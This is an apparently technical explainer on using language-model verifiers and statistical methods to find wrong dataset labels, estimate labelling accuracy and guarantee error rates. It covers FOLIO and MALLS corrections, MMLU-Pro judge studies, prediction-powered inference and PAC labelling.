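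### What the corrections did to model scores

Brunello and colleagues had Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini translate the sentences, then used the solver to test whether each formula was logically equivalent to the reference label.

| Model | FOLIO, original labels | FOLIO, corrected | MALLS, original labels | MALLS, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 50.9% | 72.7% | 66.0% | 84.0% |
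| Qwen | 47.5% | 58.5% | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4% | 61.1% | 49.0% | 58.0% |

Wrong labels hid much of the difference between the models. Correcting the labels on FOLIO increased Gemma's lead over GPT-4o-mini from 2.5 points to 11.6. A model can match a wrong label only by making an equivalent mistake, so corrections could raise the most accurate model's score the most.

Better marking may explain only part of the rise, because the models also received a list of symbols to use from the same version of the dataset as the labels. In the original version, that list could contain misspelled or inconsistent symbols such as "Studen". Giving the models the corrected symbols and scoring their answers against both sets of labels, with the symbols matched up, would separate the two effects.

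### Verdicts and the order of review

Brunello and colleagues tried two pipelines to reduce the work of rechecking. In the first, a model reads the sentence, the meanings of the symbols and the existing formula. It answers "yes" if the formula is right, "no" if it is wrong, and "?" if the model is unsure or the sentence is ambiguous. After a "no" or a "?", it also writes a replacement. In the second pipeline, the model writes its own formula without using the existing one, then judges its own formula in the same way.

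People then review the results in a fixed order: output that the program can't read, then "?", "no" and "yes". This order follows the accuracy of the pipelines' proposed formulas, from least to most accurate. In the first pipeline, averaged over three models and three datasets, the proposed formula was right 28% of the time after a "?", 51% after a "no" and 93% after a "yes".

The instructions may partly explain the low figure for "?". Under at least one prompt, the model had to respond to an ambiguous sentence by writing the other possible reading. If the existing formula already matched the reviewers' preferred reading, the replacement would be defensible but would count as wrong.

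A "yes" was less reliable in the second pipeline, where it was correct 84% of the time. There the model checks its own work, so it can repeat the misreading that caused an error. In the first pipeline, the model checks a formula that a person or another model wrote.

In an earlier system, described in *Human-LLM Collaborative Annotation Through Effective Verification of LLM Labels* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a language model gave a label and an explanation, a separately trained verifier scored the label, and the lowest-scoring labels went to people. Megagon Labs, the company behind the work, says the verifier used 150 features, about half of them from the explanations. The verifier found wrong labels better than a ranking based on the language model's own probabilities. A score can rank labels more finely than three verdicts, but this verifier needed training, while Brunello and colleagues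 needed only a prompt.

### How much reading it takes to reach 90% accuracy

An effort curve plots the accuracy of the whole dataset against h, the share of items that people have reviewed. Brunello and colleagues simulated a reviewer who corrects every wrong formula they read. If the dataset starts with accuracy a₀ and the reviewer reads it in random order, accuracy rises in a straight line:

accuracy = a₀ + (1 − a₀)h.

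Setting this to 0.90 gives

h = (0.90 − a₀) / (1 − a₀).

FOLIO starts at 57.5%, so h = 0.325/0.425, or 76%. MALLS starts at 58%, so h = 0.32/0.42, also 76%. When people review labels in order of verdict, the curve's slope at each point is the error rate of the group they are reading, so the curve is steep at first and nearly flat once they reach the "yes" group.

The table shows how much review it took to reach 90% accuracy with Gemma, the best of the three models.

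| Starting labels and order of review | FOLIO | MALLS |
|---|---|---|
| Original formulas, random order | 76% | 76% |
| New formulas from Gemma, random order | 61% | 29% |
| New formulas judged by Gemma, ordered by verdict | 23% | 9% |
| Existing formulas judged by Gemma, ordered by verdict | 20% | 5% |

The last row averages six prompts, and the row above it uses the best prompt for each dataset. With the lower error counts, the paper gives 24% and 8% for judging existing formulas.

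Much of the saving on MALLS comes from replacing labels before any human review. Gemma's translations were about 86% correct, so replacing all of GPT-4's formulas with Gemma's would have removed two thirds of the errors. A stronger model might do better, since *Quizzing the Translation* (2026) cites work in which frontier models translated over 90% of sentences correctly when given the symbols. A dataset that reaches 90% this way still contains many formulas that no person has read.

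Effort is measured in items, which can understate the reading required for FOLIO but not for MALLS. If the first 55 FOLIO items in the queue (20%) were all six-sentence stories, the reviewer would read about 330 of the 640 sentences, or 52%. The actual share is probably between 20% and 52%, since longer items tended to contain more errors. Reviewing the longest items first also beat random order, but did much worse than following the verdicts.

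Higher accuracy targets also require more human review. With Gemma's best prompt for FOLIO, people had to review 17% of the items to reach 90% accuracy and 35% to reach 95%.

### Weaker models, rarer errors and imperfect reviewers

The choice of model made a large difference. With GPT-4o-mini, people would have had to review 46% of FOLIO and 37% of MALLS, even with the model's best prompts for judging existing formulas. Gemma did worse when the prompt told it to assume a formula was wrong unless it looked for flaws and found none, or to answer "?" whenever in doubt. Brunello and colleagues excluded those prompts from the 20% and 5% figures after seeing the results on the same items, so the figures are probably a little optimistic.

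They also assume that the verifier rarely rejects correct formulas, and report that Gemma answered "no" to only about 3% of the correct ones in FOLIO. This low rate keeps people from wasting time on correct formulas, but it doesn't show how many incorrect ones the verifier accepts.

Gemma also missed few errors. It answered "yes" on around half of the items, and over 97% of those items were right. For FOLIO, this implies that it accepted roughly 84% of correct formulas (s ≈ 0.84) and about 3.5% of incorrect ones (f ≈ 0.035). Some correct formulas received a "?", which lowered s. Verifiers in other studies have often accepted a third or more of wrong answers. Gemma may have had an easier task, since many of the FOLIO errors were misspelled symbols or missing brackets and the generator, GPT-4, was already three years old. A newer generator would leave fewer and probably subtler errors.

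Suppose s and f stayed the same but only 2% of 10,000 labels were wrong. The verifier would flag about 1,760 labels, of which 193 would be wrong. About one in nine of the labels people read would then be wrong, compared with four in five in a dataset like FOLIO. That is still much better than the one in fifty they would find by reading labels at random.

Automatically replacing labels is riskier when errors are rare. The first pipeline lowered accuracy by up to 5% on the logic-course formulas, which originally had no errors. In a dataset with 2% of its labels wrong, a loss that large would outweigh any corrections the pipeline could make. The team could avoid this loss by keeping each original label until a person has compared it with the replacement.

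The simulated reviewer never makes a mistake, unlike the coders and crowd workers in earlier studies. If real reviewers corrected fewer than 76% of the wrong formulas they read, even reading all of FOLIO would not bring it to 90%. Showing reviewers the model's answer can also mislead them. Megagon Labs reports that people were more accurate when they saw a correct model label and less accurate when they saw a wrong one.

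### Measuring the labels that nobody reviews

Brunello and colleagues could calculate the 97% because they had a reference label for every item. People who review only the labels a verifier flags can count the correct labels it flagged, but not the wrong labels it accepted.

Suppose a verifier accepts 5,000 of 10,000 labels and flags the rest, and reviewers correct all 4,100 errors among the flagged labels. The project's records would be the same whether 3% or 20% of the accepted labels were wrong, but the finished dataset would contain 150 errors (1.5%) in the first case and 1,000 (10%) in the second.

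The 97% is not a safe substitute for a project's own figure. Half of the MALLS items is only about 50 formulas, and one error among 50 would be compatible with a true error rate of up to 11%. The 97% also applies only to Gemma. The 93% average for all three models includes the logic-course formulas, where every "yes" was correct because all the formulas were correct. Without them, the average falls to about 90%.

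A random sample of the accepted labels fills the gap. If W is the share of all labels that the verifier accepted, e is the error rate among them, and people have corrected all the others, then

residual error rate = W × e.

Suppose people check 200 of the 5,000 accepted labels and find 6 wrong. The estimate of e is then 3%, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 6.4%. Since W is 0.5, the residual error rate is about 1.5%, with an interval from 0.6% to 3.2%. If 20% of the accepted labels were wrong, the sample would contain about 40 errors, and the team would notice at once. The team would need a more formal procedure to guarantee that the rate stays below a chosen limit.

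The same sample gives an estimate of f. About 150 of the accepted labels and 4,100 of the doubted ones were wrong, so the verifier accepted about 3.5% of the wrong labels. For a new dataset or model, Brunello and colleagues recommend using a small calibration set to check that the verifier rarely rejects correct formulas. If that set also contains enough wrong formulas, it can be used to measure how many of them the verifier accepts.

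Reviewers should not know which labels the verifier accepted, or they may read those less carefully. The team can mix the 200 accepted labels with the doubted ones and hide the verdicts and replacement labels until reviewers have given their own answers.

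## Estimating accuracy on MMLU-Pro with and without a model judge

A team that only wants to know what share of its labels are correct can have people read a sample and count the errors. Or it can use the same reading time to measure how often a verifier is wrong, have the verifier judge every label, and correct the result for its mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) examines which method gives the better estimate from a fixed number of human labels.

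They tested both on models' answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions from the text benchmark MMLU-Pro and 1,000 from MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images. Both benchmarks have answer keys, so the researchers knew the true accuracy. They hid the key, revealed a sample of it as if people had labelled those answers, and measured how far each estimate was from the true accuracy.

### Sampling by stated confidence

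Each model gave an answer and a probability, from 1 to 100, that the answer was right. These probabilities were poorly calibrated. On MMMU-Pro, all eight models were overconfident on average, Claude Sonnet 5 by 10 points and the worst model by almost 60. But models were generally right more often when they were more confident, which is enough to improve a sample.

Choi and colleagues sorted a model's answers into up to five groups, or strata, by stated confidence. They drew a random sample from each stratum and weighted each stratum's accuracy by its share of all the answers, as with the weighted error rate for DOCKET.

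Suppose a model states high confidence in 9,000 of its 10,000 answers, and 85% of those are correct, as are 40% of the other 1,000. Its true accuracy is 80.5%. If reviewers check 100 answers from each group and find 85 and 40 correct, the plain average is 62.5%, but weighting each group by its share of the answers gives 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 40% = 80.5%. The stated confidence is used only to sort the answers, so the estimate is the same whether the stated confidence for the first group was 90% or 99%. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the estimate would still be valid, but sorting the answers would not make it more precise.

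The error in the estimate depends heavily on how the team divides its labels among the strata. GPT-5.5 was right on 80.5% of the MMLU-Pro questions, and Choi and colleagues estimated this figure 5,000 times, using 200 labels each time. The typical error (the root mean square) was 4.56 percentage points when every stratum got the same number of labels and 2.46 points when each got a number proportional to its size. By the standard formula, a simple random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points. Proportional allocation was therefore as accurate as a simple random sample of about 250 labels, while equal allocation was only as accurate as one of about 75.

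Equal allocation did badly because GPT-5.5 gave most of its answers with high confidence. Equal allocation put most of the labels in small strata that hardly affect the total, leaving few for the high-confidence stratum that largely determines it.

In theory, the best allocation gives extra labels to strata that are large and contain a mix of right and wrong answers, since a stratum where nearly every answer is right needs little checking. This allocation lowered the typical error only to 2.41 points, and it requires knowing each stratum's accuracy in advance. A team could approximate it with a pilot of ten labels per stratum, but this is hardly worth the effort because it lowers the error by at most 0.05 points.

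Choi and colleagues also give a very cautious worst-case guarantee that holds whatever the accuracies of the strata. With 200 labels allocated proportionally, it guarantees only that the chance of an error of five points or more is at most 74%, although a typical error of 2.46 points implies a chance of about 4%. Lowering the guaranteed limit to 5% would take about 740 labels.

### Correcting the verifier's acceptance rate

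The other approach starts from the share of labels that the verifier accepts, q. Accepted labels include correct ones, at rate s, and wrong ones, at rate f, so

q = sθ + f(1 − θ) = f + (s − f)θ.

Solving for the generator's accuracy gives

θ = (q − f) / (s − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the dataset of 10,000 labels with s = 0.95 and f = 0.40, the verifier accepts 8,950, so q = 0.895 and θ = 0.495/0.55 = 0.90. Here q is close to θ because the 450 correct labels that the verifier rejects nearly cancel the 400 wrong ones it accepts. If the generator were right 70% of the time, the verifier would accept 78.5% of the labels, overstating the accuracy by 8.5 points. The correction would then give 0.385/0.55 = 0.70.

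But a team has to estimate s and f from human labels, and dividing by s − f magnifies any error in those estimates. The next table shows the corrected estimate when the true accuracy is 90% and the team measures s slightly wrong. The second verifier has roughly the rates that *Beyond Consensus* found for models checking feedback on pupils' programs.

| Verifier | s measured 2 points too low | s measured exactly | s measured 2 points too high |
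|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.95, f = 0.40 | 93.4% | 90% | 86.8% |
| s = 0.96, f = 0.75 | 99.5% | 90% | 82.2% |

In general, if people have labelled n₁ correct and n₀ wrong items and the verifier has judged M others, the variance of the estimate is approximately

[q(1 − q)/M + θ²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − θ)²f(1 − f)/n₀] / (s − f)².

More verdicts reduce only the first term. In the example with s = 0.95, 200 random human labels would contain about 180 correct and 20 wrong ones, and the typical error of the corrected estimate would be 3.4 points. About 97% of the variance comes from the human sample, so running the verifier on a million more labels would barely reduce it. Counting the errors in the same 200 labels, without using the verifier, gives a typical error of 2.1 points.

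### Accurate verdicts and a small gap

The gap s − f can't be calculated from a verifier's accuracy alone, meaning the share of its verdicts that are right. If 90% of labels are correct, a verifier that accepts every label is right 90% of the time, but its gap is zero, so the correction becomes zero divided by zero.

On MMLU-Pro, 84% of Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts on GPT-5.5's answers were right, but accepting every answer would have been right 80.5% of the time. Estimating GPT-5.5's accuracy with Sonnet as the judge would have taken four times as many human labels as direct auditing. When GPT-5.5 judged the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, its verdicts were right only slightly more often, at 89%, but estimating Llama's accuracy this way needed 31% fewer human labels than direct auditing.

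That was the best result in the study. Choi and colleagues had each of eight models check the other seven, for 56 pairs per benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, 6 of the 56 pairs needed fewer human labels than direct auditing with a simple random sample. None did on MMMU-Pro, where GPT-5.5 accepted 84% of the correct answers but also 40% of the wrong ones.

Even this comparison favours the verifier, because it assumes the team can choose how many correct and wrong examples to label. With θ = 0.90, s = 0.95 and f = 0.40, the best mix of 200 examples is 160 correct and 40 wrong. But only a tenth of the labels are wrong, so finding 40 wrong ones means reading about 400 labels, and the comparison counts only the 200 that the team uses. Someone who has read 400 random labels can estimate the accuracy directly with a typical error of 1.5 points, compared with 3.2 points for the corrected estimate from the chosen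 200.

The verifier's verdicts also cost money. Choi and colleagues used AI companies' October 2026 prices to calculate how much a human label must cost before using the verifier saves money. The threshold was about 9 cents for GPT-5.5 checking Llama and ranged from 34 cents to $21.55 for the other five pairs.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, take a more favourable view of the corrected estimate and work out when it beats human labels alone. In the simplest case, the verifier is right equally often on correct and wrong labels. Call that rate r, so that s = r and f = 1 − r. With unlimited verdicts and a large random human sample, the corrected estimate has the lower variance if

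θ(1 − θ) ≥ r(1 − r) / (2r − 1)².

The verifier must be right at least 85% of the time if half of the labels are correct, 93% if 90% are correct, and 98% if 98% are correct. The required accuracy rises with the share of correct labels partly because a human sample alone gives a precise estimate when errors are rare.

### Prediction-powered inference

The corrected estimate wastes information. If people read a random sample to measure s and f, the share of correct labels in that sample is already an estimate of θ, and the correction ignores it. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses it. Let h be the share of the human sample that is correct, q_h the share of that sample that the verifier accepts, and q the share it accepts among the remaining labels. Then

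estimate = h + λ(q − q_h).

The original method sets λ = 1, so the estimate is the verifier's acceptance rate plus the average difference between the human and model verdicts in the sample. A later version tunes λ to minimize the variance. If the verifier is useless, λ falls to 0 and the estimate uses only the human sample.

Suppose people read 200 labels and find 183 correct (91.5%). The verifier accepts 184 of the same 200 (92%) but only 89.5% of the rest. The sample probably has a slightly higher share of correct labels than the rest, so the estimate should come down. With λ = 1, it falls by the full 2.5-point difference, to 89.0%. The tuned value of λ here is about 0.52, which gives 90.2%.

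For right-or-wrong labels, the tuned method amounts to stratifying the sample by the verifier's verdict after drawing it. Suppose 176 of the 184 accepted labels in the sample are correct, and 7 of the 16 rejected ones. Weighting the two groups by their shares of the whole dataset gives 0.895 × 176/184 + 0.105 × 7/16, which is again 90.2%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that no standard method has a lower variance in large samples, and that even the untuned version beats the corrected estimate unless the verifier is perfect.

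The table compares typical errors, in percentage points, for 10,000 labels of which 90% are correct and people read a random 200.

| Method | s = 0.95, f = 0.40 | s = 0.96, f = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Human sample alone | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Corrected acceptance rate | 3.4 | 7.9 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned λ | 1.8 | 2.0 |

The 50 MMLU-Pro pairs that failed Choi and colleagues' test may still be useful. The test concerned the corrected acceptance rate, and with a tuned λ, a verifier's verdicts can't make a large-sample estimate worse than the human labels alone, though they may not make it much better. With few human labels, uncertainty in λ can cancel the gain.

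Chen and colleagues' test on real data is less encouraging than their theory. They used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers, and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge the same answers. The gap s − f ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. With a sample of 41 to 49 human votes, the 90% intervals were 76–96 points wide for the corrected rate, 35–44 for λ = 1 and 27–30 for the tuned method. Chen and colleagues do not report an interval for the human votes alone, but the textbook formula gives a width of about 25 points, so the model verdicts seem to have added nothing on this task.

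### Reusing human labels from an earlier batch

The corrected estimate has an advantage when the human labels come from other data. Suppose a team measures its verifier on a batch where 90% of labels are correct and the verifier accepts 89.5%. In a new batch, only 70% of labels are correct and the verifier accepts 78.5%. Prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 and the old human sample gives 90 + (78.5 − 89.5) = 79%, which is 9 points too high. The corrected estimate is 70%, because it uses only s and f from the old batch and makes no assumption about the share of correct labels. Lee and colleagues confirmed this difference in simulations and chose the older formula for that reason.

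The method works only if s and f stay the same, as they did in the simulations. They often change, because f can rise as the generator improves, and a batch with more errors may also contain harder items. If the team draws a fresh random sample from each batch, it doesn't need this assumption and can use prediction-powered inference.

### A limit on the saving in human labels

The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between a label being correct and the verifier accepting it. With unlimited verdicts, each human label is worth up to

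1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels in a simple random sample, where

ρ² = θ(1 − θ)(s − f)² / (q(1 − q)).

For the verifier with s = 0.95 and f = 0.40, ρ² is 0.29 and the factor is 1.4, so 200 human labels are equivalent to about 280. For the verifier with f = 0.75, the factor is 1.07, which adds the equivalent of about 15 labels.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a verifier can save a team at most half of its human labels, however many verdicts the team uses, if those verdicts are right at least half of the time but no more often than the labels being judged. The theorem covers every unbiased estimate made from yes-or-no verdicts and a random sample checked by humans, provided that the method doesn't use the content of the items and the team doesn't choose which labels to check as results come in.

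To see where the limit comes from, suppose 1,000 of 10,000 labels are wrong and the verifier also makes 1,000 mistakes. If all its mistakes are acceptances, it accepts every label and is useless. It helps most if all its mistakes are rejections. It then rejects 1,000 correct labels along with the 1,000 wrong ones, and every label it accepts is correct. But a rejected label is as likely to be right as wrong, so people still have to find out how many of those 2,000 are wrong. The factor in this best case is 1.8, and it approaches 2 as wrong labels and verifier mistakes both become rarer.

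A better verifier raises the limit. If it makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the generator, prediction-powered inference can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most a factor of 2/ε. A 90% reduction would therefore require a verifier that makes at most a fifth as many mistakes as the generator. A team that has such a model should probably use it as the generator, unless it is too expensive or checking is much easier than labelling.

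Dorner and colleagues found that real savings were usually smaller than the theorem allows. On MMLU, the older benchmark on which MMLU-Pro builds, the savings factor exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. It stayed below 2 even when GPT-4 judged Llama 3 70B, a case the theorem doesn't cover because Llama 3 70B is the weaker model. Using the judge's probability for an answer instead of a yes or no raised the factor somewhat, to slightly above 2 for Llama 3 70B. Combining a verifier with stratified sampling can also exceed the limit in principle, but in their tests it rarely saved more than half of the labels that ordinary stratified sampling needed.

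### From multiple-choice answers to open labelling

The formulas apply to any label that is either right or wrong, but the count of 6 pairs in 56 is specific to these models and benchmarks. Judging an MMLU-Pro answer takes about as much knowledge as giving one, while other kinds of checking can be easier. Gemma, for example, rarely accepted a wrong logic formula in FOLIO. By Choi and colleagues' measure, using it would have taken about half as many human labels as direct auditing, partly because so many of the logic formulas were wrong. If only 2% had been wrong, using the same verifier would have taken about ten times as many labels as direct auditing. The corrected estimate is therefore unlikely to help much on a fairly clean dataset, even with a very good verifier.

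The benefit of stratifying by confidence will also vary. If a model gives nearly every label a confidence of 95, nearly all the items fall into one stratum. The team could then stratify by something else it knows about every item, such as the verifier's verdict or the length of the text.

The largest difference is probably in the human labels. Choi and colleagues took theirs from an answer key, but people who label open text make mistakes, and the verifier will make some of the same ones. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 labels are wrong. The verifier accepts 400 of them, and reviewers also miss 400, including 300 that the verifier accepted. The reviewers catch the other 600, of which the verifier accepted 100, so the team measures f as 0.17 when it is really 0.40. Both the corrected estimate and prediction-powered inference will then put the accuracy at 94%, the share of labels the reviewers judged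 correct, instead of 90%.

Choi and colleagues show how to correct for human error as well, using examples whose labels experts have settled to measure how often reviewers are wrong. To recover the verifier's rates, their method also assumes that reviewers and the verifier make mistakes independently, which is not true in this example. On items where careful experts disagree, the share of correct labels depends on whose reading is treated as correct, which neither method can determine.

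## Labelling with a guaranteed error rate

*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) presents a way to improve a dataset to a chosen standard, whereas having people review the labels a model doubts improves it by an unknown amount. A team sets the largest share of wrong labels it can accept, such as 5%, and the probability of staying within that limit, such as 95%. The method then determines which of a model's labels the team can keep and which items experts have to label. It is called PAC labelling, after a theory of machine learning from 1984. In this example, the finished labels are probably (with 95% probability) approximately correct (at most 5% wrong).

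### How the method sets its threshold

A model first labels every item and gives each label an uncertainty score, with higher scores for more doubtful labels. The team then takes these steps:

1. Draw a random sample from the whole dataset and have experts label it.
2. For each possible threshold u, count the sampled items that the model got wrong with an uncertainty of u or less. Use the count to calculate an upper bound on L(u), the share of the whole dataset that is wrong and has an uncertainty of u or less.
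3. Find the lowest score at which the upper bound exceeds the target.
4. Keep the model's labels below that score and have experts label all the other items.
5. Replace the model's labels in the sample with the experts' labels.

Suppose a team has 10,000 items, experts label a sample of 500, and the team wants at most 5% of the labels to be wrong, with 95% probability. The bounds below use the one-sided form of the exact method that Klie and colleagues recommend for spot-checks.

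| Uncertainty | Items in the dataset | Errors in the sample | Upper bound on L(u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.05 | 3,000 | 3 | 1.5% |
| Up to 0.10 | 5,000 | 8 | 2.9% |
| Up to 0.20 | 6,000 | 16 | 4.8% |
| Up to 0.30 | 7,500 | 28 | 7.6% |

With 17 errors, the bound would be 5.1%. The threshold is therefore the score of the 17th wrong label in the sample, counting from the most certain. If that score is just above 0.20, the team keeps the model's labels for the first 6,000 items, except for the 300 or so that experts have already labelled. Experts label about 4,300 items in total, including the sample. An estimated 300 wrong labels remain, and the target allows 500.

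A smaller sample needs a wider safety margin. With 100 expert labels, the second error would set the threshold. With fewer than 59, the bound would be above 5% even if the experts found no errors, so they would have to label everything.

### Why thousands of bounds need no correction

The method calculates a bound for every score in the dataset, and each bound has a 5% chance of being too low. The chance of a mistake doesn't accumulate across the bounds, because raising the threshold u only adds items, so L(u) can never fall as u rises.

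Let u* be the lowest score at which L(u) really exceeds the target. Any threshold at or below u* meets the target, so the method can fail only if it sets a threshold above u*. That requires the upper bound at u* to be 5% or less when the true share there is more than 5%, and a valid bound makes that mistake at most 5% of the time. The bounds at all other scores could be wrong without causing a failure.

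The proof treats the dataset as fixed, so the only randomness comes from drawing the sample. It assumes nothing about the model, the quality of its scores or where the texts came from. Poor scores make the method more expensive, but the guarantee still holds.

The bound does have to be valid. In an appendix, Candès and colleagues tried the textbook approximation, which adds 1.645 standard errors to the sample average. In the example above, it would allow 18 errors in the sample instead of 16 and raise the chance of missing the target from 5% to about 9%. In their tests on text, it increased the share of expert labels saved by another 2 to 4 percentage points, but the 95th-percentile error rate across runs rose to between 5.2% and 5.9%.

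### Results with GPT-4o

The main tests on text used labels from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that newer models have long since surpassed. It labelled news articles by political leaning, headlines by whether they treat global warming as a serious concern, and texts by whether they contain misinformation. The uncertainty score came from GPT-4o's stated confidence in each label. Candès and colleagues set a target error rate of 5% and ran each test 1,000 times, using existing expert labels as the reference.

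| | Political leaning | Global warming | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate with model labels alone | 37.7% | 24.8% | 18.6% |
| PAC labelling: expert labels saved | 13.8% | 28.1% | 18.1% |
| PAC labelling: error rate that 95% of runs stayed within | 4.1% | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| Fixed threshold of 10% uncertainty: labels saved; error rate | 17.8%; 3.0% | 62.5%; 10.1% | 50.4%; 7.1% |
| Fixed threshold of 5% uncertainty: labels saved; error rate | 8.4%; 1.1% | 25.1%; 0.8% | 2.7%; 0.1% |

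The fixed threshold of 10% met the target on political leaning, where it saved more than PAC labelling, but missed it on the other two tasks. The fixed threshold of 5% met the target every time but saved almost nothing on misinformation. Without expert labels, a team could not have known which threshold to use.

The savings from PAC labelling are modest. If a model is wrong on 18.6% of items, a team can keep its labels for a random 27% of the items, send the rest to experts, and end up with about 5% of the dataset wrong. By the same calculation, the team could keep 13% of the model's labels for political leaning and 20% for global warming. This comparison is unfair to PAC labelling, because it assumes the team already knows the model's error rate and needs no safety margin. But it does show that GPT-4o's stated confidence helped little. Of the labels with a stated uncertainty below 10%, between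 14% and 17% were wrong.

PAC labelling saves many more expert labels when the uncertainty scores are better. ResNet-152, an older image classifier, mislabelled 21.7% of the pictures in ImageNet, a large public collection. That is a higher error rate than GPT-4o's on misinformation, but PAC labelling still saved 60% of the expert labels. Only about 5% of the classifier's labels with an uncertainty below 10% were wrong.

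Candès and colleagues also combined two models on the political leaning task. Using GPT-4o alone saved 14% of expert labels and using Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone saved 8%, but using a small trained model, called a router, to choose between them for each article saved 42%. They trained the router to reduce the number of expert labels needed rather than the number of model errors, because a correct label with high uncertainty still goes to an expert.

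The second model may not account for all of this gain, because the researchers trained a new uncertainty score together with the router. Simply adjusting GPT-4o's scores for each news outlet's leaning had already raised the saving from 13.7% to 16.7%. The router also needs its own set of expert-labelled articles for training, which a new project would have to pay for.

### Controlling errors among the automated labels

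PAC labelling limits the error rate of the whole dataset, including the experts' labels, so the model's labels can have a much higher error rate. Suppose a model labels 2,000 of 10,000 items and gets 400 wrong, and experts label the other 8,000 correctly. The dataset's error rate is 4%, but the error rate among the model's labels is 20%. That is a problem for anyone who uses only the model's labels or studies the kind of item that the model mostly labelled.

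Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, instead control the error rate among the labels that a model supplies. Their method also starts with a random sample labelled by experts, but it uses the model's errors in that sample to estimate how many of its other labels are wrong. Suppose experts label 1,000 items and find that the model got 200 wrong. About 2,000 of the model's labels for the other 10,000 items should then be wrong too. If 20 of the 200 known errors have scores below some threshold, about a tenth of the unknown errors, or 200, should also fall below it. If 4,000 of the 10,000 labels have scores below the threshold, about 5% of those 4,000 should be wrong.

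The formal version gives each label a p-value, which is roughly the share of known errors with a lower uncertainty. Let n be the number of expert labels, n₀ the number of model errors among them, M the number of remaining labels, and p the highest p-value among the j labels with the lowest ones. The estimated error rate among those j labels is

M · (n₀ + 1)/(n + 1) · p / j.

The method accepts the largest group for which this estimate is within the target. This is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to limit false discoveries, adjusted for the model's error rate.

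In one test, the open model Qwen3-32B was wrong on 21.4% of MMLU questions. With a target error rate of 10%, the method accepted 72% of the model's answers, and on average 10.0% of those were wrong. Huang and colleagues also ran PAC labelling on MMLU with a 5% target, and 6.9% of the model labels it kept were wrong. On ImageNet, with a weaker model, 12.9% were wrong. PAC labelling did not fail in these tests, because its target applies to the whole dataset and not just to the model labels it keeps.

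Huang and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the expert-labelled items and the remaining items are drawn independently from the same distribution, which random sampling from one large dataset is meant to ensure. The guarantee also holds only on average over many samples. With 1,000 expert labels, 48% of single runs on MMLU exceeded the 10% target, although nine in ten had an error rate of 11.4% or less. With 100 expert labels, nine in ten had an error rate of 13.9% or less.

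A team may want a high probability of meeting the target in its single run. This is harder to guarantee for accepted labels because their error rate can rise or fall as the threshold changes, so the short proof for PAC labelling no longer works. *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) tested a method that divides the permitted chance of failure among up to 20 thresholds. To show with 90% probability that at most 10% of accepted outputs are wrong, the method needs at least 51 sampled outputs beyond the threshold, with no errors among them.

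Methods like this often accept no labels, which counts as meeting the target. In Balaji's simulations, the method missed its target in at most 0.3% of all runs. But in one setting where it rarely accepted any labels, it missed the target in 69% of the runs where it accepted some, usually by a small margin. A team therefore needs to know how often a method accepts any labels, as well as how often it misses its target.

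Even a perfect score can't make up for an inaccurate model. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the smallest share of items that a model must leave unlabelled to bring its error rate from μ down to a target ε:

(μ − ε) / (1 − ε).

This is 34% for GPT-4o on political leaning with a 5% target. The calculation needs only an estimate of the model's error rate, so a team can do it before building anything.

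### Using a verifier's score

Any number can serve as the uncertainty score, including a verifier's estimate of the chance that a label is wrong. This estimate differs from the verifier's uncertainty about its own verdict, since a verifier can be very confident that a label is wrong. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses uncertainty about the verdict to limit wrong verdicts. Its judge model accepts or rejects an answer if its confidence is high enough. Otherwise, it searches the web and judges the answer again, and if its confidence is still too low, it marks the item for human review. The paper's proof covers two thresholds fixed in advance, but the basic procedure tries many pairs and picks the best. The paper also reports a more cautious version that corrects for this selection.

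A verifier's yes-or-no answer works poorly as a score. In the earlier dataset of 10,000 labels, the verifier with s = 0.95 and f = 0.40 accepts 8,950 labels, of which 400 are wrong. Keeping these and having experts label the rest would leave 4% of the dataset wrong, within a 5% target. But a sample of 500 would contain about 20 of these errors on average, and the method allows only 16. About 78% of samples would exceed that limit, and experts would then have to label the entire dataset because all the accepted labels have the same score.

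Adding a small random number to each score breaks the ties, so the threshold can fall within the accepted group. The team could then typically keep about 85% of those labels. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) uses the same method for confidence ratings, because models asked for a number between 0 and 1 tend to give the same few values. A verifier that gives finer scores would be better, since random numbers don't help separate right labels from wrong ones.

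The team has to finish all regeneration before drawing the expert sample, which measures how often the current labels are wrong at each level of uncertainty. If the generator replaces some of them afterwards, the bound applies to labels that are no longer in the dataset. The new labels may also be worse than their scores indicate, because regeneration gives wrong labels more chances to pass the verifier's check.

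Balaji measured a similar effect. He set thresholds using single solutions to mathematics problems, then applied them to the solution that a verifier scored highest out of 32. The error rate among accepted solutions rose to as much as 1.52 times the target. Choosing the calibration solutions in the same way restored the guarantee, but in three of the four main cases the method then accepted at most 0.5% of solutions.

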